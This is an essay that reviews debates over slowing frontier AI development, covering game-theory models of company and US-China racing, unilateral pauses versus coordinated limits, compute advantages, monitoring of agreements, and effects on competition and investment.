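*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) extends the model to three competing companies. Each gains from finishing first, but a catastrophe caused by one would ruin them all. If they race, they finish in 18 months with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A common rule that suits all three would extend the time to 69 months and cut the probability to about 4%.

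The common rule is much more drastic than it sounds. By the paper's formula for arrival dates, taking 69 months means spending only about 0.06% of compute on capabilities research, which is nearly a pause.

In Gan's model, the prize for winning explains more of the haste than the companies' indifference to the harm they might do each other. At racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce H by 0.083. Impatience and disregard for rivals' losses would explain why a company passes up a reduction of 0.0075, but not one eleven times as large. The prize accounts for the rest because Gan assumed the racing speed and set the pull of the prize to match it. The result shows that a strong prize could produce such a race, but real companies may also hurry because they think the danger is small.

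If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partly, and the safety gain is much smaller than under a common rule. Devoting compute to safety doesn't by itself substitute for a common pace. If all three companies had to devote 25% of their compute to safety while racing, the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. The White House accord, which provides for audits but doesn't limit speed, wouldn't slow the race in this model.

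Anthropic cited competition as a reason for weakening its own rules in February 2026. Earlier versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* had committed the company to stop training if its safeguards fell behind its models, but version 3.0 dropped that unilateral promise. Kaplan told TIME that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training, and that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. In June, the company warned that a developer that slowed down alone could make the world less safe if less cautious developers carried on, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026).

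Yet by the end of November, Anthropic had adopted a 14-day waiting period and delayed a large training run by six weeks, without waiting for other companies. Competition evidently allows a single company some restraint, though it may not allow enough.

### Alexander, Irving and stopping alone

In *Against SURA* (31 October 2026), Scott Alexander criticises "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the idea that a company should stop regardless of what its rivals do. He would prefer a global pause lasting decades (Plan A), but wants a fallback in case that never happens. Under this fallback, Plan C, the companies that care most about alignment build a lead over the rest. They then pause together to do alignment research for as long as the lead lasts, and release superintelligence just before the others catch up.

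Alexander argues mainly that stopping now would throw away the lead that Plan C needs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that people should prepare for failing to get a global pause, but expects reasonable forms of SURA to help even then. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects more strongly in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He thinks Plan C is functionally the same as the cruder argument for racing, that the good side must build dangerous technology first because it is the good side.

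Irving replied on 3 November that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. In the version Irving defends, a company stops its frontier training, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments, and moves the staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. It resumes if nobody else follows. The company can define the pause to suit how its own teams work, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with the whole industry, and then adapt the definition as others join.

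Irving's reply weakens the objection that a pause would ruin the company, but a trial pause still uses up some of the company's lead. If no competitor follows within two months, a company with a six-month lead loses up to a third of it. Whether the pause is worth that loss depends on how likely competitors are to follow, and there is hardly any evidence about that.

Much of this dispute applies less to a slowdown. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and its rivals keep up their speed. They catch up in six months if the leader stops, but take two years if it slows to three quarters of its former speed, and a law or an agreement might be in place by then. A slowdown on a fixed schedule also avoids the problem Irving raises about conditional pauses, because managers don't have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether rivals are responding. Alexander's complaint about telling safety-minded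 employees to resign hardly applies to a slowdown.

Alexander's point about timing does apply to a slowdown. He wants to save the lead until AI is on the brink of superintelligence, because such AI could help most with alignment. Gan's models favour early safety work, but Gan assumes that researchers learn as much from a month of safety research at the start as at the end, which Alexander would dispute. If he is right, a company that slows down now is using up its lead too soon. But a company that saves its lead has to recognise when AI is close to superintelligence, and then stop when it has the most to gain from continuing.

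### Can the United States afford to slow down?

American companies have Chinese rivals that an American law can't slow down directly. In an October 2026 piece for Forethought, Parrack argued that the United States could still pace its research, because its lead of a few months matters less than its much larger stock of chips, about nine times China's. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast if their AI is equally good.

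The speed advantage is smaller than the compute advantage because researchers can't run everything in parallel. Parrack's two figures fit a square-root rule (√3.5 is about 1.9), which Gan also assumes. The rule lets us test how much slowing down the advantage could allow. In the table, both companies start by spending 64% of their compute on capabilities research, and the Chinese company keeps that share throughout.

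| Situation | American research compute, compared with Chinese | American research speed, compared with Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 3.5 times | 1.9 times |
| American company halves its research compute | 1.75 times | 1.3 times |
| American company cuts research to 15% of its compute | 0.8 times | 0.9 times |
| Same cut, and the Chinese company doubles its compute | 0.4 times | 0.6 times |

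So the argument works well for a moderate slowdown. The American company could halve its research compute and still move faster than its Chinese rival. The 15% cap that Dean and Larsen propose would make it slightly slower, at 0.9 times the rival's speed. A six-month lead would then last about five years if neither side copied from the other.

Slowing research also leaves more chips for other work. If China put half its compute into research and the United States put in the same amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left as China for running AI in the economy and the military. Parrack thinks this would protect the country even if their models were about equally good. That seems right for many jobs, but a large number of weaker models may lose to a few stronger ones that can find flaws the others can't.

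One objection Parrack considers to his own argument is that China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. If the leading American company had a quarter of the country's chips, it would have 2.25 times as much compute as a fully pooled China and move about 1.5 times as fast. The 15% cap would reduce that to about 0.7 times China's speed, and a six-month lead would disappear in less than two years.

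Another objection is that export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips, might fail. If they did, a company under the cap could have a lead of less than a year and a half, according to the rough estimate in the last row of the table. Loosening the cap as China bought or made more chips would reduce this danger but give up some of the safety.

The United States might also lose its lead by accident, for example by underestimating a Chinese model that nobody outside has seen. An American company three months behind and moving at 1.9 times the Chinese speed could in principle catch up in a little over three months, but in practice it would take longer because the company in front would have better AI helping with its research.

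### How long is the lead?

Estimates of the American lead vary. Dan Wang puts it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and the compute advantage at seven to one rather than nine. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, calculated in December 2026 that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind the best public American models. Kimi is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it. In October, Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in hacking ability. American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so comparing public models probably understates the lead.

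The short lag between American and Chinese models makes it harder to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation. If an American company delays a model for three months, a free Chinese model of similar ability may appear before the delay ends. But the lag may be short partly because Chinese companies learn from American models. Lifland and colleagues therefore expect a slowdown in the United States to slow China as well, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

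*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how a follower benefits from the leader's discoveries. In the model, a country six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from those discoveries. It has less left to copy as it catches up, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely. With as many chips as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. Nobody has measured the 81%, which comes from fitting the model to assumed figures, including the 12 months.

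The same paper warns that if the follower keeps racing, a waiting period that makes the leader do research with an older model lowers the leader's own risk but raises the risk for the world. Most of the delay comes late, when the follower can catch up at a very dangerous stage. Rules that reserve fixed shares of compute for customers and safety research avoid this problem by spreading the delay more evenly.

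Parrack points out that if China can steal the weights of the best American model, the United States could lose most of its lead overnight. He counts this as a reason to slow down, because companies aren't on course to withstand attacks by a determined government and need time to improve their security.

### Does a slowdown need an agreement with China?

Parrack asks whether the United States has room for some pacing, while the AI Futures Project asks how much would be enough. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing and look for ways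 to slow China down.

If Lifland is right about how long alignment will take, even a nine-to-one advantage in chips isn't enough. If one or two extra years would be enough, as Amodei hopes, a slowdown in the United States alone might provide much of the benefit. Nobody has good evidence on how much time is needed, so it makes sense to pursue an international agreement and adopt some domestic limits in the meantime.

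Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. That depends on what each would do if it knew the other was holding back. A promise is worthless without enforcement if each would still prefer to race. If each would prefer to hold back too, the main problem is trust, which inspections can help to solve. Gan finds that both mutual restraint and mutual racing can be stable, so a shared interest in slowing down doesn't ensure a slowdown.

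Gan's agreement also becomes harder to keep over time. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a country that cheats later can advance faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, but under six if it cheated after two years. In the example, monitoring is no longer worth its cost once the catch-up time drops below about seven months, in month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement going until month 32, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

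That is a serious difficulty for the AI Futures Project's proposal, in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. Five years is nearly twice as long as the agreement in Gan's example lasts, even when monitoring is cheap. The exact length depends on invented payoffs for each country, but the problem remains as long as both sides keep adding chips. An agreement that also limited new chips would avoid much of it.

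### Would pacing protect the leading companies?

The political scientist Dave Karpf worries that pacing could entrench the leading companies. A law requiring audits, permanent evaluators and detailed records costs a small company a much larger share of its income than it costs Anthropic or OpenAI. Competitors that agree to hold back their products also look a lot like a cartel, so Amodei asks for government help where the law forbids such agreements.

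How a limit affects the leaders' position depends on the rule. A limit that applies only to the most capable models should weaken it, because everyone below the frontier can catch up. Requiring newcomers to get a licence before training anything large would probably strengthen it. Exempting smaller developers until they approach the frontier would reduce Karpf's problem, though someone would have to monitor how quickly they were approaching.

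More competition isn't clearly safer, however. Decker argues that companies need a lead and some market power to afford costly precautions. In Gan's model, each company races harder as the number of companies grows. But if every company in the model publishes its discoveries immediately, nobody can get ahead, so they all slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan concedes that real companies would publish late and keep some work private, and that foreign rivals would read the results too.

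### Setbacks, investment and a vague word

The writer Venkatesh Rao has raised the possibility that pacing would speed up AI progress by preventing setbacks. Parrack counts this as an advantage, since the United States would then give up almost no progress by pacing. Suppose a company at full speed loses four months a year to failed runs and forced pauses, and so makes eight months of progress. At 80% of full speed, it loses only one month and makes 8.8 months of progress. Mild pacing could therefore speed up AI when the aim was to gain time, though it would still prevent some accidents. At half speed, the company makes at most six months of progress even if nothing goes wrong, so a limit that severe would still slow it down.

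wolajacy fears that a pause would end the boom in investment that drives AI progress. Investors are easily frightened, and once the momentum had gone, restarting would be difficult. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers the risk of not restarting for an extremely long time to be low, because people would be unlikely to forget about something so useful. She seems right about a permanent stop, but a slump lasting several years is easier to imagine. It is less likely under a slowdown that lets companies keep selling to customers.

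The investment objection also conflicts with the rebound argument. If investors lose interest, there will be fewer unused chips when the limit ends, so the rebound will be small. If they keep paying for chips throughout, the rebound may be large, but investment won't slump. Early in the limit, the rebound seems the greater worry, because companies can't quickly cancel chips they have already committed to buy. Gan notes that one leading AI company gets most of its compute under multi-year commitments made well before it uses the chips.

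In November 2026, Leicht argued that the term "pacing" is too vague to legislate. Politicians who support it may have quite different laws in mind, and those laws would burden different people. A 60-day waiting period mainly inconveniences researchers. A 15% cap on research compute leaves customers with more chips but could make a company lose its lead. A safety gate might stop a careless developer for a year without affecting a careful one. Nobody can estimate the burden of a pacing bill until it specifies which models it covers, what it limits, who does the measuring and how the limit ends.
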